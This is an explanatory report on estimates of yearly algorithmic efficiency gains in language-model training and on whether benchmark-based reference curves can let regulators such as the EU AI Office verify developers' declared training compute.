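Whitfill calls this "very much a first-pass argument", and the factor of nine is probably too large because the two exponents come from different formulas. In the Chinchilla formula, the exponent describes how quickly the loss above the floor shrinks. Ho and colleagues set the floor to zero, so their exponent describes how quickly the whole loss shrinks, which is slower. For a model with a loss of 2.0 and a floor of 1.82, halving the part above the floor cuts the whole loss by less than 5%. Leaving out the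 floor makes both their exponent and their yearly effect smaller, so most of the distortion cancels when Ho and colleagues divide the yearly effect by the exponent. It doesn't cancel when Whitfill combines their yearly effect with the Chinchilla exponent.

Ho and colleagues tried adding a floor and got similar exponents, but the fitted floor for WikiText-103 was zero, so the check shows little. They attribute the low exponent to the range of compute in their data. The objection still stands, because developers differ in efficiency, nobody knows how those differences relate to scale, and the bias could go either way.

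Anson Ho, one of the study's lead researchers, conceded much of this in Epoch AI's newsletter. He called the assumption that all developers are equally good at a given time "clearly false", and described Whitfill's argument as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill had also found a bug in the study's code, though fixing it barely changed the numbers.

Ho still thinks that the compute needed falls severalfold each year, because different estimation methods all point to fast progress. That agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the methods work backwards from published models, and Whitfill's objection applies to almost any estimate made that way. Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers assign compute or algorithms at random, or data in which something unrelated to algorithm quality changed how much compute developers used.

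### The figure in reports from 2026

Policy documents and research papers mostly still use the older numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment written for policymakers, says algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of roughly two to six a year, citing a 2024 study, and uses the same range in its outlook to 2030. That range matches the March interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which converts to yearly factors of 6.3 and 1.8. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) also quotes 8.4 months with the March interval, and Epoch AI's web summary of the study still gives 5 to 14 months.

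*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites Ho and colleagues and newer work for an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The low end is close to Ho and colleagues' central estimate, although the interval in their NeurIPS paper extends down to 1.5.

A regulator who took the range of two to six times a year at face value would expect a two-year-old curve to overstate the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 4 to 36. The NeurIPS interval gives a factor of 2 to about 4,100.

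## 2024 to 2025: reference curves are used to infer undisclosed compute and proposed to regulators

Ho and colleagues estimated how quickly a reference curve goes out of date. Meanwhile, other researchers at Epoch AI were using such curves to estimate undisclosed training compute, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish no figure for most of their leading models. In 2025, a study for the European Commission's research centre proposed that regulators use the same method to check the training compute that developers declare.

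### Estimating compute from benchmark scores

Benchmark scores are Epoch AI's fallback. Its researchers use the developer's own figure if there is one. Otherwise they count operations from the model's size and training data, or estimate compute from the chips and the hours of use. When too little is public for any of these, they follow a procedure described in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models:

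1. Collect scores on many benchmarks for models of known training compute. Epoch AI's examples are benchmarks such as MMLU, GPQA and BigCodeBench, and models such as Llama 3, Mistral Large and Nemotron-4.
2. For each benchmark, fit a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) to the scores as a function of training compute.
3. Take the undisclosed model's score on each benchmark and read the implied compute off the curve.
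4. Hold back some of the scores, repeat the fit, and check that the estimates are still reasonable.
5. Combine the result with any other evidence about the compute the developer had available.

A sigmoid suits a benchmark because scores have a floor and a ceiling. Weak models do little better than guessing, and no model can score above 100%. If *x* is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, the curve can take the form

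score = *f* + (*c* − *f*) / (1 + e^(−*k*(*x* − *m*)))

where *f* is the floor, *c* is the ceiling, *m* is the value of *x* at which the score is halfway between them, and *k* sets the steepness. To infer compute, the researcher solves for *x*:

*x* = *m* + (1/*k*) × ln((score − *f*) / (*c* − score))

Inferring compute from a benchmark score works badly near the floor and ceiling, where the curve is almost flat. For example, if a multiple-choice test has a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, and a tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points halfway up the curve, a one-point error there changes the implied compute by a factor of 1.2. At a score of 95%, the same error changes it by a factor of 2.2. A checker therefore has to replace a benchmark once the best models get nearly everything right.

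Averaging over many benchmarks reduces errors that affect a single score, such as errors from a lucky run or an awkward prompt. It doesn't remove drift, because a better training method tends to raise a model's scores on most benchmarks at once. Testing the curve on held-back scores doesn't reveal drift either, because those scores are about as old as the ones used to fit the curve and can't show how well it suits a newer model.

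### Fitting only to efficient models

Epoch AI guards against drift by limiting which reference models it uses. To estimate compute for the leading language models of 2024, it fitted the curves only to models with algorithmic efficiency similar to or better than that of Meta's Llama 3 family. This excludes older models that needed more compute for the same score, so the curve gives a lower compute estimate for a new model than a curve fitted to all models would.

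Inferring a model's undisclosed training compute from a reference curve works if the model is about as efficient as the reference models. Epoch AI had good reason to assume this for the largest American developers in 2024, and it wanted only a best guess. A regulator who suspects under-reporting can't make the same assumption, because the developer's efficiency is part of the dispute.

### Why the estimates must stay out of later curves

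Epoch AI also warns that anyone who studies how benchmarks relate to compute should exclude compute estimates made from benchmark scores. Its database records the method behind each compute figure, so users can filter out those estimates.

Using a compute estimate read off a reference curve to fit the next curve is circular. The estimate lies on the first curve by construction, so including it makes compute and scores look more closely related than they are, even though it adds no new information about compute.

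Fitting a new curve to compute estimates inferred from an old one carries the old curve's error into the new one. Suppose a developer used an undisclosed 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and a two-year-old curve gives 1.6 × 10^25 for the model's score. If a researcher enters that estimate in the database and fits a new curve, the estimate will pull the curve towards 1.6 × 10^25 at that score. The new curve will have a recent date and include recent models, but it will still reflect two-year-old methods. The next developer to reach that score with 2 × 10^24 FLOP and report it honestly may then seem to be under-reporting.

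### How well compute predicts benchmark scores

The sigmoids in Epoch AI's procedure come from *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), a study by Owen, an Epoch AI researcher. It covers 11 model architectures at 36 sizes, and the largest models used about 100,000 times as much compute as the smallest. The benchmarks were MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied language tasks.

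Owen used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its number of parameters and training tokens. He then converted the loss into "scaled compute", the compute needed to reach that loss with the best split between parameters and training tokens. This makes oversized models such as Gopher comparable with better-proportioned ones. He then fitted curves that relate scaled compute to benchmark scores.

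To test the curves, Owen left out the models with the most scaled compute, fitted a curve to the rest and predicted the missing scores. Predictions over a tenfold increase in compute missed the overall score by 6 percentage points on average. The error grew gradually as the gap in compute widened, and curves fitted only to weak models predicted poorly because scores can rise steeply at higher compute. Single tasks were harder to predict than overall scores. The error was below 10% for more than half of them but much larger for some, particularly multiple-choice tasks.

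These tests predict scores from compute, but a checker has to infer compute from scores. One of Owen's forecasts shows how uncertain that inference can be. He estimated that models would reach 80% on BIG-Bench, about human level, at around 6 × 10^25 FLOP of scaled compute, with about a 90% chance of reaching it by 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This leaves about a 10% chance that a score of 80% takes more than eight times as much compute as his central estimate.

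The tests also provide little evidence about drift, because Owen held out models by scale instead of by date. They show how well a curve extends to larger models, but a regulator needs to know how well it extends to later ones. Scaled compute is the amount a developer with a well-proportioned model would have needed, so a developer with a badly proportioned one will have used more than the curve implies.

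### How much compute a benchmark point is worth

Epoch AI later plotted scores on two harder benchmarks against training compute. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP struggled to beat random guessing, and some did worse than chance because they misunderstood the question format. Above 10^24 FLOP, scores rose by about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, scores rose by about 17 points, with much more scatter.

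The slope gives a simple conversion for GPQA Diamond:

factor in compute = 10^(difference in points ÷ 12)

The same formula with 17 in place of 12 applies to MATH Level 5.

| Difference in score | Factor in compute, GPQA Diamond | Factor in compute, MATH Level 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 points | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 6 points | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 12 points | 10 | 5.1 |

Epoch AI reports a standard deviation of 2 to 4 points for most models' GPQA Diamond scores, so measurement noise alone can change the implied compute by a factor of about two.

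The yearly gain from better methods is not much larger than this noise. If the compute needed for a given score halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, and a developer who uses the same compute a year later gains about 5 points. A developer who reports only 1/2.8 of the true compute also produces a gap of about 5 points. With one model and one benchmark, a checker would struggle to distinguish either gap from chance and could not tell which of the two causes was responsible.

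The slope is uncertain. Errors in the compute figures tend to flatten a fitted line, which makes each point seem to require more compute than it does. If the larger models are also newer, better methods steepen the line, which has the opposite effect. Comparing the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 avoids this second problem because Meta released them on the same day. The larger model scored 6 points more with 4.8 times the compute, a slope of about 9 points per tenfold increase. At that slope, a three-point difference corresponds to a 2.2-fold difference in compute. But both scores are noisy, so this is weak evidence that the true slope is below 12.

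### Models with the same score and very different compute

The data behind Epoch AI's comparison also show how far individual models lie from any single curve. The table lists some of them.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 33% |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 42% |
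| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 42% |
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 51% |

Google's Gemma 2 27B, released a year after GPT-4, slightly outscored it with a tenth of the training compute. Epoch AI also finds that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 do better on both benchmarks than older models trained with the same compute, and attributes this to algorithmic progress.

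Release dates don't explain every gap in training compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek and the American chipmaker Nvidia released DeepSeek-V2 and Nemotron-4 340B about five weeks apart. Both models scored 42%, but Nemotron-4 took 18 times as much compute to train. Part of the reason is that DeepSeek-V2 is a mixture of experts and uses only 21 billion parameters for each token, while Nemotron-4 uses all 340 billion.

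Any reference curve assigns these two models the same implied compute. A curve midway between them on a logarithmic scale gives about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, four times what DeepSeek used and less than a quarter of what Nvidia used. A checker with a threefold tolerance would question DeepSeek, even though both companies published enough detail for Epoch AI to calculate their compute. The two models are from the same spring, but the gap between them is 18-fold, which would take almost three years of drift to produce at a halving time of eight months.

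Post-training can also produce large score gaps between models trained with the same compute. Epoch AI lists the same training compute for Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released three months later. The later model scored 7 points more on GPQA Diamond and 17 points more on MATH Level 5, where 17 points corresponds to a tenfold increase in compute. The sampling settings differed slightly between the runs, but most of the gain more likely came from better post-training. In September 2024, Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 58% on MATH Level 5 with almost the same compute as Llama 3 70B, which had scored 22%. At 17 points per tenfold increase, this gap corresponds to a factor of about 130 in compute. Anyone who estimated compute from that benchmark alone would have badly misjudged at least one of the two companies' models.

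In a more recent example, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 did, although GPT-5 is the later and generally stronger model. A reference curve based on benchmark scores would imply the reverse. The total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs once it had learned to scale up post-training productively.

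### Confidence bands

Epoch AI attaches one of three labels to the figures in its database, and each label stands for a 90% confidence interval.

| Label | Interval | When Epoch AI uses it | Equivalent on GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | The developer reported the details, or they follow without assumptions | About 6 points either way |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | An important detail is ambiguous | 12 points either way |
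| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | The estimate rests almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported details | About 18 points either way |

Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of the speculative category, because the estimate of its training compute depends on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. Epoch's researchers calculated an interval of 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which is much narrower than a factor of 31.

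These intervals are wide for a regulator trying to tell whether a model exceeded the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the Commission wanted the whole interval to lie above the threshold before accusing anyone, the estimate would have to exceed 3 × 10^25 for a figure rated confident, 10^26 for one rated likely and 3.1 × 10^26 for one rated speculative.

Some of the reference points are uncertain too. Epoch AI's guide lists Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, as an example of a model with known training compute. Epoch AI calculated the database figure of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP from press reports that training cost less than €20 million, assuming a price of €1.9 per chip-hour and chips running at 30% of peak speed. For GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, it combined a published figure of ten trillion training tokens with a speculative 200 billion parameters. It labelled the result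 "likely", which means the true value could be ten times higher or lower. Both models are in the data for the GPQA Diamond comparison. A regulator with access to developers' documentation could build a reference curve from much better figures.

### The proposal to European regulators

Erben and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the EU's enforcement authority use benchmark scores to verify declared compute. The four researchers are outside experts, and their recommendations are not the Commission's position. One of them, Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, also worked with Ho on the study of halving times, so the proposal is not fully independent of Epoch AI's estimates.

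A regulator would use Owen's link between loss and benchmark scores to estimate a model's loss from its scores, then use a scaling law to infer its pre-training compute from that loss. The method could apply to declared models and to models that developers never reported. Erben and colleagues say that this would work "in theory". They suggest it for spot checks on models clearly below the threshold, and recommend that a model that performs unusually well for its reported compute should "trigger further investigation".

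Restricting the check to models declared far below the threshold makes sense, because a developer who falsely declares 10^24 FLOP to escape the EU's rules must have used at least ten times that much. A check that can't detect a twofold understatement may still detect one that large. But honest developers can also produce gaps of this size. DeepSeek-V2 used a tenth of the threshold and matched a model that used almost twice the threshold, so it is the kind of outlier that would trigger an investigation.

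The proposal doesn't say how well a model must perform to count as an outlier, or how to allow for better algorithms when inferring compute. The AI Office could partly correct for better algorithms by plotting each new model against others from the same few months, using the compute figures that developers must give it on request. But this curve would depend on the declarations it is meant to test. If several developers under-report, the curve will underestimate compute and other false declarations will be harder to spot.

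Erben and colleagues do give a threshold for a different check, which compares a developer's hardware-based and parameter-based estimates. They would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. Honest estimates normally agree within a factor of two, so the threshold leaves a wide margin for mistakes.

The wide margin also allows large understatements to pass. Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP, reports the hardware estimate honestly and understates the other estimate as 9 × 10^24 to get under the threshold. The two figures differ by a factor of 4.4, well within the tenfold margin. The honest figure is still above the threshold, however, so a more careful developer would falsify both.

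Erben and colleagues suggest a third estimate to make fraud harder. Developers must document energy consumption, so the regulator could use it to infer the hours of chip use and then calculate compute. Records from cloud companies would give only an upper limit on the size of a training run, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Neither method relies on the model's ability, so drift doesn't affect them.

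The AI Act also allows the Commission to classify a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, even if its training compute is below the threshold. Benchmark scores high enough to cast doubt on a model's declared compute may also be high enough to justify this classification without settling how much compute was used. The compute check would then be useful mainly as evidence that the developer gave false information, and that accusation requires a more precise estimate than current reference curves provide.

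### A warning about imprecise trends

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, considers a stricter setting, in which states check each other's large training runs and may be determined to cheat. One of its methods is to repeat randomly chosen parts of a training run and compare the results with the developer's records. A dishonest developer might invent records that pass this test, so the report lists further tests that genuine records should pass. One is that the performance of the model's saved intermediate versions should follow a scaling law as training proceeds.

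They warn that empirical trends such as scaling laws "are imprecise and may only apply in a limited domain", which could make such tests less useful. More experiments might show how exact the trends are, but they note that the range of possible training set-ups is large. They consider heuristic tests like this one, along with other supplements to repeating the training, too limited or too easy to evade to serve as the main evidence.

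The warning is about a test in which Baker and colleagues assume the inspector has the code, the data and many saved versions of the same model. An outsider with benchmark scores has much less information. They have one finished model and a curve fitted to other companies' results, and they don't know the training method. If scaling laws are too imprecise for the inspector to rely on heavily, the outsider should rely on them even less.

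The same drift that makes honest developers look suspicious in the EU could help a state cheat on an agreement that limits total computing. The state might exaggerate the compute behind a permitted model to hide the chips it is using for something else. Baker and colleagues suggest scaling-law checks as one defence, since an exaggerated figure should look too high for the model's performance. If the curve is outdated, however, the figure may look right. A developer whose methods are four times as efficient as those behind the curve could claim four times its true compute and match the curve exactly.

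Baker and colleagues recommend responding to any ambiguous finding by first asking for clarification, then opening a focused investigation if the answer doesn't resolve it. This would suit a capability-based compute check, since distillation or an efficient architecture can explain a large gap and the developer can document either.

### Adoption by December 2026

The AI Office now has the powers it would need to run such a check. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the enforcement powers that took effect in August also let the Commission evaluate models and restrict access to them. The office could get the scores by evaluating a model and the declared compute by requesting documentation.

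The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It is not publicly known whether the AI Office or any other authority compares the compute developers report in their answers with what their models can do.

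## 2025 to 2026: newer estimates of the yearly gain run from almost nothing to sixtyfold

The halving time of about eight months is based on how well models predict text and covers only pre-training. Developers have since made large gains through post-training, especially with reasoning models, which they train to work through a problem at length before answering.

The yearly gains measured by loss and by benchmark scores may have diverged. Eli's online post *recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* quotes an informal guess by Anson Ho that progress in loss alone had been "somewhat lower than 3x" a year over the previous two or three years. Estimates based on benchmark scores are mostly higher and differ far more from one another.

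A benchmark stops being informative when scores are near its floor or ceiling, so measuring a long trend takes several benchmarks. Researchers first had to find a way to compare models tested on different ones.

### One scale for 38 benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on a single scale. Each model *m* has an ability *C*m, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D*b and a slope *α*b. Together these predict the score:

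score = σ(*α*b × (*C*m − *D*b)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI fits to benchmark scores. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%.

The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs have a score, but two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through a third that shares a benchmark with each. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the team set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

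On this scale, the original GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 2.65. The highest ability among available models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so assumptions about them can't distort the ability figures.

A single ability score does not show which skills a developer's models specialise in. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, but several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A developer that specialises in the skills that most benchmarks test will score higher, and so appear to have used more compute, than an equally large developer that does not.

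### From ability to a yearly gain

To estimate how fast methods improve, Ho, Denain and colleagues related ability to training compute *F* with a straight line:

*C* = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*

The slope *k* is how much ability a given increase in compute adds, and *b* is the quality of the methods. Reaching ability *C* takes compute *F* = exp((*C* − *b*)/*k*). If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*).

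The slope *k* has to come from models that differ only in compute. Otherwise, it would include some of the improvement from better methods. The team used three families from Meta (LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), because the models in each family share their algorithms and data but differ in size. Each family supplied four models, for a total of 12. The average *k* was 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of ability.

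With that slope they calculated *b* for the other models, left out models known to be distilled, and looked at those that set a new record for ability. Among these, *b* rose by 0.297 a year:

exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) = exp(1.77) ≈ 6

The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell about sixfold a year, a halving time of 4.6 months.

A rougher calculation gives the same answer and makes the weak point easier to see. The ability of frontier models rose by 0.55 units a year. At a slope of 0.168 units of ability per natural-log unit of compute, matching that rise with old methods would have required multiplying compute by exp(0.55 ÷ 0.168), or about 26, each year. Developers increased the compute of their largest training runs about 4.5-fold a year, so better methods account for the remaining factor of about six.

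The yearly gain is thus a residual, the growth in ability that growth in compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it with the Solow residual, the part of output growth that capital and labour do not explain, which economists use to estimate productivity growth. Any error in estimating how much compute contributes therefore causes an error in the estimated yearly gain.

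### How much depends on the slope

The yearly gain depends on the slope, which differs among the three Llama families. The last column of the table shows how much extra compute each slope implies for a model 0.3 units more capable than one of known compute.

| Family used for the slope | *k* | Yearly gain (95% interval) | Extra compute implied by 0.3 units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times (2 to 10) | 5.3 times |
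| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times (1 to 10) | 4.5 times |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times (7 to 50) | 12 times |

A lower slope raises the estimated gain because less of the growth in ability is then due to compute and more is due to better methods, which makes Δ*b* larger. Each unit of ability also corresponds to more compute, so the same Δ*b* converts into a larger factor. Ho, Denain and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it, and they estimate an overall yearly gain of 1 to 50 times.

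The same uncertainty affects a checker even on the day the curve is fitted. Suppose the Llama 2 slope is right and a developer honestly reports using 4.5 times the compute of the known model. A checker using the Llama 3.1 slope would expect 12 times, so the developer would seem to have left out almost two-thirds of its compute. Drift adds to this error as the curve ages.

Small errors in measured ability also matter. To test whether companies tune their models to popular benchmarks, the team compared benchmarks whose results companies publicise with benchmarks they ignore. Measured ability was 0.12 units higher on the publicised ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but at the average slope it corresponds to a factor of two in implied compute.

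The paper's appendix tries several other methods:

| Method | Yearly gain | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slope from the Llama families, models that set ability records | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Slope from the Llama families, models with the best methods for their date | 9 times | 3 to 40 |
| Slope from all models, models that set ability records | 2.7 times | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Slope from all models, models with the best methods for their date | 3.5 times | 2.6 to 4.8 |
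| One regression on compute and release date | 20 times | 7 to 40 |
| Direct comparison of models with similar ability | 10 times | 2 to 400 |

The estimates that take the slope from all models are probably too low, because larger models are often newer and use better methods, which steepens the line. For the same reason, it is hard to separate the effects of compute and methods in the regression on compute and date. The direct comparison needs no slope, but each of its trend lines is based on only a few models.

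Other researchers have mostly used the central estimate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, cites a sixfold yearly gain for modern models. But its own forecast is that effective compute will grow tenfold a year, with cheaper hardware and higher spending contributing a factor of almost four, which leaves less than threefold for algorithms.

### Setting records and catching up

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, distinguishes two kinds of gain. The frontier gain is the contribution of better methods to models more capable than any before them. Estimating it requires guessing what older methods would have achieved with far more compute than anyone gave them. The catch-up gain is the fall in the compute needed to match an ability that some model has already reached. Researchers can observe this fall directly from release dates, scores and compute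 estimates.

Matching an existing model's ability can be faster than reaching it first, because developers can distil that model or use it to write training data, can draw on published methods, and know in advance that the goal is achievable. The first model to reach a given ability may also have used much more compute than necessary, which makes later models look like a large improvement.

Scher combined Epoch AI's compute figures with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of a series of index scores, Scher fitted a trend line through the models that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model. The median of these lines gives a 16-fold fall in compute a year, and an average weighted by Scher's judgement of their reliability gives 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60. Compute halves every 2.9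 months at the median rate and every 2 months at the weighted average.

The individual lines range from a twofold yearly gain at a score of 50 to about 30,000-fold at a score of 45. The 30,000-fold figure is at least partly an artefact of timing, because xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute. Without that score level, the weighted average falls from 57-fold to about 25-fold.

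The method is also more sensitive to underestimates of compute than to overestimates. It selects the model with the least compute at each score, so one underestimated model can set the trend, while an overestimated one usually drops out. Early versions of the analysis gave a gain of 200-fold a year, until Scher corrected a few wrong entries in the database.

Shah, one of the Google DeepMind researchers behind the Rosetta Stone paper, argued that such scattered results show that the method is unreliable. Shah first blamed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, but withdrew this explanation after Scher removed both and still got a weighted average of 44-fold and a median of 16-fold. Shah still thinks Scher's method overstates the gain, partly because newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks, but agrees that threefold a year is too low an estimate for catching up.

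Some of the measured gain also comes from extra computation when the model is used. Scher compares two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later and beat the older model with about a tenth of the training compute, which works out to an efficiency gain of roughly 40-fold a year. But it is a reasoning model that writes much longer answers, and it costs more to run.

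After weighing other evidence, Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200, which is lower than the headline figure. The headline figure is the upper end of the range in *The Closing Window*, so that range mixes a catch-up gain with the older pre-training figure.

### Which gain matters for a given model

A regulator would mostly check models that developers declare to be below the threshold. If such a model's scores imply more than 10^25 FLOP, older and larger models have already reached its ability, so the catch-up gain is the relevant one. The frontier gain matters when a model scores higher than every reference model and the checker has to extend the curve. Such a model has probably passed the threshold anyway, so its developer has less reason to report a false figure.

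However, Scher's rate describes the most efficient model at each capability level. It suggests how little compute an honest developer could declare, and most honest developers will have used more. A checker who assumed 60-fold progress a year for every model would rarely accuse an honest developer but would miss almost every false declaration.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) shows the difference within one dataset. The study covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Its regression splits each score into the effects of training compute, release period, developer and factors specific to the model.

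Progress shared by all developers cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first period and the last, or about 3.5-fold a year measured from the middle of each period. The training compute of the smallest model that could reach a fixed, modest score fell much faster, by a factor of 50 among major developers and about 8,000 with small developers included. Over the 26 months after January 2023, when a model first reached that score, these factors equal roughly 6-fold and 60-fold a year. The 60-fold figure matches Scher's headline estimate, but Mertens and colleagues give no details behind it, and a few unusual small models could account for it.

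Differences between models of the same age are as much of a problem for a checker as the yearly rate. Models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, after allowing for compute, period and developer. If that spread is fairly symmetrical, a checker with an up-to-date curve and a sixfold tolerance would still question roughly one honestly reported model in ten. On MATH Level 5 the spread was 186-fold. Some of this spread is noise in the scores, which a checker cannot remove either.

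*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) seems to show very little drift. For each of six benchmarks, the researchers estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed at a given pre-training compute. They fitted this boundary to open models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The boundary rose on MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, on a test of following instructions.

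This is weak evidence that curves stay accurate, because each test period lasted only three months. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, three months of progress reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.6, which is equivalent to about two points on GPQA Diamond at the slope Epoch AI found. The test is also not very sensitive to compute. A boundary that ignored compute was off by 3.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 for the fitted one.

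### Three figures of about threefold

Until these studies appeared, a threefold yearly gain looked well established because several sources had arrived at it separately. Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (revised in February 2026) that three of the best-known figures measure different things and agree only by coincidence.

The first is the eight-month halving time, which Byrnes thinks mostly reflects a few old improvements, above all the switch to the Transformer, that save more compute as models grow. Developers scaled up their models every year, so the saving also grew, and the formula counted this as a steady stream of new methods.

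The second figure comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that progress was about fourfold a year. That would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years, which Byrnes finds implausible for algorithms alone. Byrnes suspects that the guess includes engineering work that keeps chips busy. If a company buys more chips, sees its utilisation fall from 60% to 40%, and then restores it to 60%, its engineers have achieved a 1.5-fold speed-up. Counting both this speed-up and the new chips as gains would count the same improvement twice.

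The third figure comes from a 2025 study of prices by Gundlach and others, which estimated that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls threefold each year. Byrnes accepts the figure but attributes the fall mainly to distillation. Because the figure concerns the compute for running a model, a check of training compute requires a different number.

Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer itself, have saved less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year. Better data adds a further gain, which Byrnes doesn't try to quantify in general. Byrnes admits to having no experience training language models, and several of the figures behind the estimate are guesses.

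One example does include a guess for data. Nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's open project, can train a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes splits this 600-fold saving into 6 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for engineering, 5 for better algorithms and 8 for better data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations, by a combined 40-fold over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year, which is fairly slow despite the large saving in dollars. However, the split was chosen to fit the total, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards.

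### Combining the estimates

In Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026, Ho surveyed the published estimates, which ranged from 1.1 to 300 times a year with error bars included. Ho's own best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, counting all training compute, including post-training. As of late November, *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject, included no newer estimate of the overall rate.

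Ho doubts the guess too, and writes that it could change from one day to the next. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs are not that different. Ho gets a lower estimate, two to five times a year, by directly comparing GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about the same training compute and does much better on MMLU.

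Post-training is the largest gap in the evidence. Ho and a colleague estimated that early reasoning models improved on GPQA and MATH by about as much as a tenfold increase in compute would have given. That was a single large step, though, and companies publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to fit a trend. Most of the estimates in the survey rest mainly on pre-training.

The latest pooled estimate is lower. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, needed a rate for a model of how AI might speed up its own development, and averaged four estimates:

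| Estimate | Yearly gain | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price of running open models at a fixed GPQA Diamond score, after removing hardware improvements | 3.2 times | 1/2 |
| Pre-training compute for a fixed perplexity | 2.7 times | 1/6 |
| Compute for a fixed accuracy on ImageNet | 2.5 times | 1/6 |
| Experiments on language-model designs, counting only gains that do not depend on scale | 1.1 times | 1/6 |

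The pooled rate is 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. The experimental figure comes from a total gain of 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023, which is almost nothing per year.

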